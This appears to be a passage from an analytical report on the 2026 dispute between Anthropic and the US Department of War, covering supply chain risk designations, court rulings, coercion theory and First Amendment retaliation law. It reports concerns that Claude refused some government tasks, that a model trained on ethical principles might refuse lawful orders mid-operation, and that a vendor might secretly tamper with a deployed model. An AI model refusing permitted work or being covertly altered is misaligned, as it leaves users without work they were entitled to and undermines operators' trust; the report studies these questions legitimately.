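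The D.C. Circuit described it as a dispute over whether the contract prohibited the use, which left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed. But Michael wrote in his memorandum that the terms clearly permitted the use. The department's file does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task or the operation's legality or morality. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the operation, and no one disputes that Amodei told the department before 27 February that Anthropic had no objection.

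The department might still have wondered, when planning its next operation, whether another question from Anthropic would lead to a refusal. The press reports are also hard to reconcile with Amodei's public claim that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, unless asking a question does not count as objecting.

The government also cited a memorandum that Amodei sent to Anthropic's staff on 27 February, which the news site The Information published. In it Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement with the department as "safety theater" and accused both parties of "straight up lies". He thought the department disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. Officials could reasonably have resented the memorandum, but it cannot explain the designation, because Hegseth signed that on 3 March. The government's index dates the article to 4 March,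 and nothing suggests that he knew of the memorandum earlier.

### Effects on agencies, contractors and revenue

Federal agencies began acting on Trump's post the same day. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, a service for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Many of the agencies that followed had little to do with defence, including the Treasury, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

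Law firms warned clients that the measures might apply broadly, and defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, many aiming to end it. One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

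Anthropic estimated that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the department, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had an interest in showing harm when it made these forecasts. In response, the government cited news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave the reports little weight because she had suspended the posts and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, so most of the measures were not in force during that growth.

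The D.C. Circuit took a milder view of the harm in April, when it declined to suspend the section 4713 designation. MeriTalk quotes the court as describing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The court was considering only that designation, which stops contractors from using Claude on defence contracts. Anthropic's forecast also covered the boycott by contractors and the ban across the government, so the two assessments conflict less than they seem to.

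Some customers may leave even if no order applies to them. After the D.C. Circuit's final ruling in September, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

### The contacts that continued

On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. Two days earlier he had called the company "an unacceptable national security threat". The government later argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever rights the contract gave the department. That argument is hard to reconcile with one possible explanation for why Michael kept negotiating, which is that he hoped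 a signed contract would restore some trust.

Anthropic and the government resumed contact in April over Mythos, the company's new model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before announcing on 7 April that it would make the model available for defensive cybersecurity work. It later gave government partners access and committed resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April for talks that Anthropic's evidence describes as "productive and constructive".

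News reports from about that time said the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the department's own National Security Agency had begun deploying it. Officials might have thought it safer to use Anthropic's model to look for software flaws than to rely on it in combat, but the government gave Lin no evidence explaining the difference.

Bot Mutiny reports that Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider the section 4713 designation. Lin set aside the section 3252 designation in August, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one in September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed three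 major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

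## When does a customer's pressure become coercion or retaliation?

Bargains and robberies both involve conditional proposals. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out, "your money or your life" could come from an armed robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. Philosophers usually call the robber's proposal a threat, because it makes people worse off if they refuse, and the company's an offer, because it doesn't.

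"Worse off" needs a point of comparison. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay "Coercion" began the modern debate, used the normal or expected course of events, now known as the baseline. A passer-by normally keeps both wallet and life, so the robber's proposal puts anyone who refuses below the baseline. Someone who turns down a holiday package stays at the baseline, because they would have gone without the holiday anyway.

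Nozick saw that "expected" has two meanings. In one of his examples, quoted in Kiener's *Coercion*, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning promises to skip the next beating if the slave does as he asks. This is an offer compared with what usually happens (the statistical baseline), but a threat compared with what ought to happen (the moral baseline), because nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. That works for the slave, but preferences cannot decide every case. Most people would prefer free electricity, yet a power company does not coerce customers by cutting them off when they don't pay.

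Alan Wertheimer used the moral baseline in *Coercion* (1987). He argued that a proposal is coercive if it meets two conditions. Refusing must leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, usually because the proposer would violate their rights, and the recipient must have no reasonable choice but to give in. A threat to trample someone's flowers meets only the first condition.

The choice of baseline decides many commercial disputes. Suppose a ten-year customer says it will leave unless a software vendor drops a restriction. This is a threat by the statistical baseline, because the vendor expected the customer to renew, but not by the moral baseline, because the customer never promised to. According to the ethics handout *Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt similarly thought that a merchant who raises prices is merely making a poorer offer. The moral baseline suits commerce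 better, since otherwise nearly every price rise would be coercive. Its weakness is that people must first agree on who is entitled to what. The Department of War thought it was entitled to every lawful use of a model it paid for, and Anthropic thought it was entitled to sell something less, so each could sincerely accuse the other of coercion. Wertheimer himself accepted that different disputes may need different baselines, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*.

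Some philosophers keep morality out of the definition of coercion. They think a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is justifiably coercing the gunman. Others think even a threat to do something lawful can be coercive if it has no proper connection to the demand. Kiener gives the example of threatening to report someone's crimes unless they enrol in a clinical trial.

Most theorists also think that pressure counts as coercion only if it succeeds. On that view, the department's ultimatum of February 2026 was at most attempted coercion, because Anthropic did not give in. A customer's actions after a refusal may instead be retaliation.

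### Duress, retaliation and pressure through third parties

Contract law's version of coercion is economic duress. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of American law, people can cancel an agreement if they made it because of an improper threat that left them no reasonable alternative. This is very close to Wertheimer's test, because he developed his theory by studying how American law treats contracts, plea bargains and blackmail. A threat to break an existing contract can be improper if it is made in bad faith, but it usually isn't improper to threaten not to make a new one.

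A vendor can claim duress only if it gave in to the pressure. A vendor that refuses a government's terms and suffers for it is more likely to sue for retaliation, which the First Amendment prohibits when the government is punishing speech. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a county in Kansas and often criticised its commissioners, who voted to end his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work because of what they say, even if the government could have ended the contract for no reason. On the same day, in *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, the court extended similar protection to a towing company that the city had dropped from its list of towing contractors after the owner refused to contribute to the mayor's campaign and supported an opponent.

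To prove retaliation, a contractor must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took materially adverse action against it, and that the speech caused the action. This is the D.C. Circuit's test, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applies the Ninth Circuit's slightly different test, under which the action must be one that would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking, and the speech must have been a substantial motivating factor.

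If the contractor proves all three, the burden shifts to the government to show that it would have acted the same way without the speech, not just that it could have. The Ninth Circuit accepted this defence in 2026, when a federal employees' union challenged one of President Trump's executive orders. The talking points issued with the order contained hostile remarks, but the order itself had none and rested on legitimate national security concerns.

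The government has another defence when it manages its own contracts. In *Umbehr* the Supreme Court borrowed a balancing test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which a school board had dismissed a teacher for criticising it in a letter to a newspaper. Courts weigh the speaker's interest in discussing matters of public concern against the government's interest in running its services efficiently. A complaint about late invoices would probably not qualify as a matter of public concern. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the two civil liberties groups filed with a brief supporting Anthropic, presents limits on AI surveillance as a matter of "immense public concern". The balancing test applies only when the government acts as a contracting party. Courts give it less latitude when it uses its sovereign power, meaning its power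 to govern.

Governments can also punish a speaker by pressuring other people. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. One distributor stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court held the scheme unconstitutional, although the commission had no power to ban anything. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused New York's financial regulator of pressing insurers to drop the group because of its gun-rights advocacy. The court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed and rejected the argument that a regulator cannot suppress speech by targeting business relationships.

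### Five responses to a vendor's refusal

Suppose a government department uses an AI model under a contract that excludes one lawful use. The department asks the vendor to drop the exclusion, and the vendor refuses and explains why to a newspaper. The table lists five ways the department could respond, roughly from mildest to harshest.

| The department's response | Does it leave the vendor with less than it is entitled to? | Legal position |
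|---|---|---|
| Declining to buy more | No | Lawful, unless the speech was the reason |
| Ending the contract | No, if the contract allows it | Lawful, unless the speech was the reason |
| Threatening to compel supply | Only if the law does not authorise it | Unclear for usage policies |
| Excluding the vendor from unrelated work | Yes, unless the vendor is unfit for that work too | Needs fair procedure and a reason other than punishment |
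| Ordering others to shun the vendor | Yes | Needs statutory authority, and suspect if the vendor's speech prompted it |

No vendor has a right to a sale, so the department can decline to buy more and say openly that the terms are unacceptable. The law is more complicated if its real reason was the newspaper article. In *Umbehr* the Supreme Court left open whether bidders for new contracts have the same protection as existing contractors. The Ninth Circuit has since applied the Pickering test to an official's refusal to award contracts and to a school district's decision to stop taking pupils to a farm because of its owner's tweets.

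The baseline test and the law can therefore disagree. Under the baseline test, the customer's reason doesn't matter, because the vendor loses the same sale either way and was never entitled to it. A court, however, treats a refusal over the terms differently from a refusal over the article. Wertheimer's approach could give the court's answer if the vendor were entitled to have the customer ignore its opinions when deciding whether to buy, but that entitlement comes from the First Amendment, which binds only governments.

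A vendor that signs a federal contract accepts that the agency may terminate it for convenience, so the warning "drop the exclusion or we will terminate" would rarely amount to duress. Here too, the motive could make an otherwise lawful termination unlawful. When Judge Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no. *Umbehr* strongly suggests that it could not. But the department could still prevail under the Pickering test if the vendor's public statements had seriously disrupted the work, for example by revealing operational details.

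Compelling supply is different because the vendor can no longer refuse to sell. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before others. The company is paid, but wilful disobedience is a crime. It is unclear whether the Act can override a usage policy. The Commerce Department's rules for these orders let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". A vendor could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, and that it does not sell an unrestricted model. The government could reply that a vendor's terms should not block orders under a law meant for emergencies. The government would have a harder time demanding a model without technical restrictions, since the vendor might have to train a new one.

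If the Act covers usage policies, a threat to invoke it resembles the police officer's threat to shoot. Philosophers who define coercion without reference to morality would call the threat coercive and then ask whether it is justified, while Wertheimer would probably say that the vendor is not entitled to refuse. If the Act does not cover them, the department is threatening to take away a right to refuse that the vendor still has. Retaliation is hard to prove in either case, because the government wants the product rather than the vendor's silence. TechNet separately objects on First Amendment grounds, accusing the department of compelling Anthropic to alter an "expressive product".

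The threat can work as a bargaining tactic even if the government would lose in court. Nozick required only that the recipient find it credible, and few companies want to test an unsettled emergency power that carries criminal penalties. Using the power as an ultimatum is therefore harder to defend than issuing a formal order, which would at least commit the government to a legal position that the vendor could challenge.

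If the vendor is excluded from unrelated work, a dispute over intelligence software might stop it from selling a translation tool to the housing department. The vendor has no right to that sale, but exclusion takes away its "right to be considered for government contracts in common with all other persons", which Lin quotes from a D.C. Circuit decision. Exclusion also fits Kiener's description of a threat with no proper connection to the demand. Federal rules require an agency to give a company notice and a chance to respond before debarring it, and TechNet notes that debarment may not be used "for purposes of punishment".

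The department could still have a good reason. A supplier that falsified its test results for one agency is a risk to all of them, and the other agencies don't have to wait until it deceives them too. The vendor has a right to equal consideration only if it is a responsible supplier. A disagreement over one use does not by itself show that it is irresponsible, so the department would need separate evidence that the vendor is dishonest or its product is unsafe.

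An order to shun the vendor affects companies that have no part in the dispute. David Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) describes an employer who offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island. The offer might be legitimate, if ungenerous, but not if the employer is also preventing anyone from building a boat. A department that tells other firms to stop dealing with a vendor likewise closes off the vendor's other sources of income, which makes the department's own terms harder to refuse. Such a secondary boycott goes well beyond managing a contract, so the department could not rely on the Pickering balance. If it ordered the boycott because of the vendor's speech, *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* would also count against it.

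Not every instruction to contractors is a boycott, though. Like any buyer, a department may decide what goes into the weapons it buys. The difficult cases involve tools that contractors use to do the work. TechNet reports that under the section 4713 determination, contractors had to ask "is Claude touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract?" Banning Claude-written code from a missile system can be a genuine safety measure. Banning contractors from using Claude to draft the invoice is harder to justify, and banning them from using it in work for unrelated customers is a boycott.

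In practice, the vendor's speech may be nearly impossible to separate from its negotiating position. An executive who tells a newspaper "we will not allow this use" is giving an opinion and refusing a term in the same sentence. The timing, the officials' own words and the scope of the response are all evidence of motive. A department that only stops buying the disputed product is probably objecting to the term, but that explanation is less convincing if it also goes after the vendor's unrelated business. Two courts that looked at much the same events of February 2026 still disagreed about the motive.

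### When the vendor has the power

President Trump and Secretary Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. The charge deserves to be taken seriously, because a vendor with few rivals can do serious harm by withholding its product. Joan McGregor argues, in work summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that coercion in a market consists of using superior bargaining power. In her view, a stronger party coerces a weaker one if the weaker party has no alternative, the stronger party can influence whether it suffers a serious harm, such as loss of life or security, and the stronger party exploits this. An army that relies on a single model could fit that description despite its military power.

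Joel Feinberg's account also helps the department. In one of his examples, a millionaire offers to pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the mother sleeps with him. Feinberg calls the offer coercive even though the millionaire neither caused the illness nor owes her the money. A government could argue that a company similarly exploits soldiers' danger when it withholds a tool they need to survive, and that its good intentions do not reduce the pressure.

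Wertheimer's test is less favourable to the department, because a customer is not normally entitled to a product on terms the vendor has never offered. Zimmerman would ask whether the vendor had prevented the customer from finding a substitute, and Anthropic had instead offered to help the department move to one. McGregor's account fits the department's reliance on Claude in classified work, though Hegseth denied that the department lacked alternatives. Even under Feinberg's account, a customer that can switch within months is under much less pressure than the mother.

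A supplier that withholds something it has already promised is in a much weaker position. In the 1960s Loral, an electronics company, had a $6 million contract to make radar sets for the US Navy and bought some of the gears from Austin Instrument. Austin stopped deliveries and demanded higher prices, as well as orders for parts Loral needed for a second Navy contract. Loral asked ten other manufacturers, but none could deliver in time, so it gave in and later sued. In *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), New York's highest court held that Loral had agreed under duress.

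An AI vendor would be acting much like Austin if it suspended a working model mid-contract until the customer accepted a new exclusion. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, raised a related fear in court in May 2026, citing a "very real prospect of new red lines". But Anthropic was defending two exclusions that had been in its terms from the start. New exclusions in a future contract would be a poorer offer, like Frankfurt's merchant raising his prices.

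The other part of the charge is that Anthropic campaigned in public while it was negotiating with the department. John Stuart Mill wrote of "the moral coercion of public opinion", and a company that gives interviews during negotiations can make it harder for officials to hold out. But no government is entitled to freedom from criticism, so by the moral baseline an interview does not coerce it. A vendor would come much closer to coercion if it threatened to publish confidential drafts unless the department accepted its clause. That would resemble blackmail and might also break a promise of secrecy. The known emails between Anthropic and the department contain no such threat.

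The department's complaint was still understandable. People who negotiate in private don't like to see the talks reported in the press, and they may reasonably trust the other side less afterwards. A private company could end the relationship for that reason alone.

### Powerful private customers

Suppose the customer is a large bank instead of a government department. The First Amendment does not restrict the bank, so it can generally stop buying from a vendor, or end the contract as the terms allow, because it disliked an interview with the vendor's chief executive. The Constitution may also protect the bank's decision. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected a peaceful boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi by Black residents seeking civil rights. A bank with purely commercial aims would have a weaker claim to that protection.

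The bank can't use the Defense Production Act to compel the vendor to work, and if the vendor breaks its contract, a court will usually award money instead of ordering it to keep working. But the bank may bar all its divisions from buying from the vendor, even for unrelated work. A government that did the same would deny the vendor equal consideration, which governments owe their suppliers and private companies don't. The vendor's moral baseline, the treatment it is entitled to, is therefore lower when its customer is private, even if the vendor loses just as much money.

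Ordering others to shun the vendor is risky for the bank too. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), a small appliance shop accused the department store next door of using its buying power to make manufacturers and distributors cut off the shop or supply it only on worse terms. The Supreme Court held that such a boycott would violate antitrust law even though it targeted a single shop. A bank that agreed with other banks to boycott a vendor could face a similar claim. If it induced the vendor's other customers to break their contracts, the vendor could also sue the bank for interference.

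Private customers can also cause economic duress, and a big one can do so just by not paying. Totem, a small shipping company, carried materials for Alyeska, the consortium building the Trans-Alaska pipeline. After delays, Alyeska ended the contract, which it was free to do. Totem claimed it was owed between $260,000 and $300,000, but it was close to bankruptcy and settled for $97,500. In 1978 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that Totem could try to undo the settlement if it proved that Alyeska had deliberately withheld money it knew it owed.

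## Does openness protect a vendor in court?

Anthropic's two exclusions had been in its terms with the Department of War from the start, and Dario Amodei had defended them in emails, an essay and a newspaper interview before the department designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic could therefore argue that a vendor planning sabotage would be unlikely to announce its objections first. In August 2026 a federal judge in California accepted a version of that argument. In September, two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel upheld a separate designation, largely because they focused on whether Claude would work when the military needed it.

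### Two definitions of supply chain risk

In 2010, Congress worried that the global trade in information technology exposed the military to attacks through its suppliers, and it then passed what became section 3252. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and other agencies can use it too. A Lawfare analysis of the dispute found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, in September 2025.

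| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| To what end | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" a system's operation | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" a product's operation |
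| What the law protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | Covered information technology and the data on it |
| Findings needed | Exclusion is necessary, and nothing less intrusive is reasonably available | The same |
| Warning the supplier first | Not required by the statute | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Where to sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

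An adversary has to be hostile in some sense. The department's own 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The phrase "any person" could cover a friendly American company, one of its employees, or a hacker who breaks into its systems.

The verbs also differ, since subverting a system means working against its owner, while an engineer might be said to manipulate a product just by adjusting it. But both lists begin with sabotage and malice, and courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. Under that approach, "otherwise manipulate" means something close to sabotage, and an openly stated limit would not qualify. Under a looser reading, it covers any deliberate change to what a product will do, including training a model to refuse.

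### The California rulings

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 26 March and again in her final ruling on 27 August. The March ruling suspended President Trump's ban on federal use of Claude, Secretary Hegseth's order to military contractors, and the section 3252 designation. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her as finding no support in the statute for the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential adversary in this way.

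Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, had written that Anthropic's restrictive terms amounted to an "operational veto" and therefore met the definition in section 3252. Lin held that the section targets "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She found the same purpose in a Senate report on the law, which discusses counterfeit and malicious code, neither of which closely resembles a clause the customer can read before signing.

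By the summer the government had a better argument. It now claimed that a company this hostile might turn to sabotage if it could not get its way, so it no longer had to show that the terms themselves were sabotage. Lin thought the government had never explained the "inferential leap" from openly insisting on a contract term to secretly poisoning a model. Many defence suppliers could hide something in an update. Anthropic stood out only because it had asked questions and explained in public why it was refusing. If that were enough, the secretary could designate any supplier he found too arrogant or difficult to trust, and the requirement that a designation be necessary would mean very little.

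The department also had to show that it had considered less intrusive measures. Hegseth stated that none were reasonably available, but the file contains no discussion of any. His six identical letters to congressional committees should have explained which measures the department had considered and why they would not work, but did not. An obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had offered to help with. The government replied that this would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. That concern is reasonable, but Michael had not raised it in his memorandum, and Lin pointed to existing rules that restrict subcontracts with debarred companies.

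The department's regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, whose job is research and engineering, wrote this one. The government called such lapses harmless. Lin disagreed, because Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had been better informed. That seems unlikely, since he had already told the public that his decision was final. But his public commitment also supported another of her findings, that officials had assembled their reasons after the decision.

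#### Retaliation and due process

The government argued that Anthropic had no First Amendment claim because a bargaining position is not speech. Lin answered that a company can speak about public affairs while it negotiates. She relied on *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a union's pay negotiations with a state as a matter of great public concern. In her view, Anthropic was discussing a much larger subject than one contract, namely how far any government should use AI for surveillance and war.

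She inferred the motive from the timing, a day after Amodei's public statement, and from the officials' complaints about the company's arrogance, ideology and conduct in the press.

The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the department had used Claude under the same two restrictions for two years while vetting the company and praising its product. She also cited a government filing from that summer that described a fear that Anthropic would secretly alter its models "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the penalties by accepting the department's clause.

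The filing is weaker evidence than Lin suggests. A department could believe that any vendor might tamper with a model and still have more confidence in a vendor that had accepted its terms. Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February also favours the government on this point, because he threatened the designation unless Anthropic accepted all lawful uses, and there is no sign that he told Amodei to stop giving interviews. Lin's argument is strongest on the breadth of the response. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term may explain why the department dropped Claude, but it does not explain why the Treasury had to drop it too, or why a military supplier could no longer use it for civilian work.

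Lin's due process ruling concerned the lack of warning. The government can violate due process when it officially stigmatizes a company and also takes away a legal right, though stigma alone is not enough. Anthropic had lost its right to compete for federal work on equal terms. Lin drew on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about the Chinese company Hesai, which the Department of Defense had put on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The court held that, without a particular need for urgency, the government must disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company respond before listing it.

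A warning might have made a difference in Anthropic's case, because Michael's main fear was that the company could disable or change Claude during an operation. Anthropic's engineers could have explained that they had no access to deployed models. Secrecy did not justify the lack of a warning, since the government later filed its whole record in public.

#### The order to contractors and the limits of the ruling

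The government conceded that Hegseth had no power to order contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic, and argued that the order therefore had no legal effect. Lin replied that the head of the department had issued it without qualification, and that the department could have enforced it quietly by denying new contracts to firms that disobeyed. She reasoned that judicial review would have no purpose if an order could escape review because it was unlawful.

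Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim steps. She also gave Anthropic no right to the department's business. Her March order expressly let the department move to other AI providers, and in August she repeated that it could lawfully end its contracts with the company. But she decided to cancel the designation instead of sending it back for better paperwork, because she had found that it violated the substance of the statute as well as its procedures.

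### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the section 4713 designation separately in the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao declined to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, they worried more about "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a conflict than about Anthropic's losses. They did not decide whether the designation was lawful, but agreed to hear the case quickly.

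At the argument on 19 May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". In the D.C. Circuit's final opinion of 25 September, Katsas, joined by Rao, developed the same concern about reliability.

Katsas begins with the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, quoting Amodei's description of this training as giving Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Amodei was presumably trying to reassure people that Claude would behave well, but the court treated his description as evidence that a private company deliberately shapes what the model will and won't do. Anthropic's openness about its methods therefore helped the government's case.

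The opinion then cites Claude's past refusals and the dispute over its use in a military operation. Katsas found "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude by the department or its contractors as a risk covered by section 4713.

He deferred to the executive branch on how much risk is acceptable. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's view that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the competing risks. This argument is serious because judges cannot test Claude in a war room, and soldiers may be harmed if judges wrongly cancel an exclusion.

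On due process, the majority held that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. Section 4713 lets an agency act first and hear the supplier afterwards if the matter is urgent. Anthropic had questioned the urgency in its motion for a stay, because the department was requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it. The department might answer that it needed time to replace a tool its staff depended on, but did not want contractors to build more on it in the meantime.

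The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for supporting more regulation of AI. The majority described the speech more narrowly than Lin, who had asked whether the government was punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising the department's position. A judge could accept that nobody cared about Anthropic's views on regulation and still think officials were angry about the criticism.

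Henderson dissented. Law & Crime reported that at the May argument she said that "for the life of me" she could not see "any evidence of maliciousness", and Bloomberg Government reports that she called the designation "a spectacular overreach". A summary published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse with the D.C. Circuit docket says she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the statutory definition. The word "not" is probably missing, because the summary presents this argument as her reason for dissenting, and as written it contradicts what she said in May.

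### Why the courts disagreed

Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority were looking at many of the same facts.

| Issue | Lin | The D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Refused government tasks | A problem with the commercial model, with no sign of malice | Evidence that built-in restrictions can stop government work |
| Anthropic's query about a military operation | A question that led to no action | A reason to doubt that Claude would perform |
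| The nature of the limits | A contractual promise that Anthropic could not enforce technically | Restrictions built into the model, as well as contract terms |
| The speech at issue | Public criticism of the department | Support for regulating AI |
| The department's motive | Making an example of a critic | Rejecting a vendor that refused an essential term |

The wording of the statutes partly explains the split. Section 3252 required the government to classify Anthropic as "an adversary", and Lin would not treat a difficult negotiator as one, but section 4713 did not require that classification. Both sides accepted that the laws were separate. Anthropic (2026) called section 4713 "a different statutory authority" in its brief, and MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that, after Lin's August ruling, the government told the D.C.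 Circuit that the designations were "distinct agency actions".

The difference in wording between the two definitions only partly explains why the courts disagreed. Both definitions mention sabotage and malice, so Lin's distinction between covert acts and open positions could also apply to section 4713. The majority's conclusion is easier to support if "otherwise manipulate" includes restrictions that a vendor adds openly and without ill will. The First Amendment applies equally in San Francisco and Washington, so the definitions can't explain the courts' disagreement about retaliation.

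One likely reason the rulings differ is that Lin had more to review. Her case included Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's order to every contractor, and she treated their scope and tone as evidence of a wish to punish. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a single exclusion from the department's supply chain, which looks much more like an ordinary purchasing decision. But Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, so the posts of 27 February were relevant to his motive in both cases.

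Lin also relied on unrebutted evidence from Anthropic's staff about testing and access. The D.C. Circuit learned about Anthropic's training methods from much the same material but drew the opposite conclusion, mainly because it was using the evidence to answer a different question. A refusal caused by cautious training is almost no evidence that a company is planning sabotage, but it is some evidence that its product might refuse again.

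Deference to the government then divided the judges further. The statutes refer to a "risk" that someone "may" do something, which is a low threshold if judges accept the government's predictions. Lin said her answer would be the same under the greatest deference, because the government had given no concrete reason to expect sabotage. Once the majority had found some support for the department's fears, it left the executive to balance the risks.

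The distinction between contractual and technical restrictions may have mattered most. Lin concentrated on Anthropic's contractual limits, while the majority concentrated on limits built into the model. If the limits were only contractual, an officer who ignored them might face a legal dispute later, but Claude would have done the work. Limits built into the model might prevent the work from being done at all.

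The majority's reasoning is weakened because the department's demand would not have solved the problem it described. Even after a vendor accepts an any-lawful-use clause, its model can still refuse a lawful order, as OpenAI's might. The department could reply that a vendor's signature is some evidence of how it will train its next model. That is plausible, but it makes the designation depend on a judgement about Anthropic's intentions, the part of the case for which the government had the least evidence.

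### Sabotage and reliability

Lin's argument from openness is sound but limited. Suppose 1,000 vendors privately object to some use of their product, and ten of them would secretly tamper with it. A tamperer does best by signing the contract and keeping quiet, so suppose only one of the ten refuses openly, compared with half of the other 990. Then one of the 496 vendors that refuse openly is a tamperer (about 0.2%), compared with nine of the 504 that sign (about 1.8%).

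The numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever tamperers are less likely than honest vendors to object openly. A company that publishes its convictions does reveal a possible motive, and the government can still reply that it should compare Anthropic with vendors that have no objection and therefore no moral reason to interfere. If one in 1,000 of those vendors would tamper, a vendor that openly refuses is about twice as risky.

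The department cannot easily use that comparison, though, because a vendor hiding an objection signs the same contract as a vendor with none. If the department punishes vendors for disclosing objections, it keeps the ones that hide them, which are the most dangerous objectors, and teaches the honest ones to say less next time. It would then learn about their objections only when something went wrong.

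Disclosing a restriction does little to address concerns about reliability, because a product can fail without anyone intending it to. An intelligence officer can learn from Anthropic's published ban on mass surveillance what the company objects to, but not whether Claude will mistake a lawful search for a forbidden one.

The military also has reason to fear a model's refusals more than ordinary faults, such as a loose wire in a radio, which happen more or less at random. A model trained on ethical principles is most likely to refuse when an operation is violent or morally contested, which may be when lives depend on it. Tests might miss these refusals if the real situation is stranger than anything the testers imagined.

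Openness helps a little. If a vendor publishes the principles it trains its model on, testers know where to look for unwanted refusals, and a buyer can ask for a version that behaves differently, such as Claude Gov, which Anthropic provided. But the buyer learns how reliable the model is by testing it, and openness only makes the tests easier to design.

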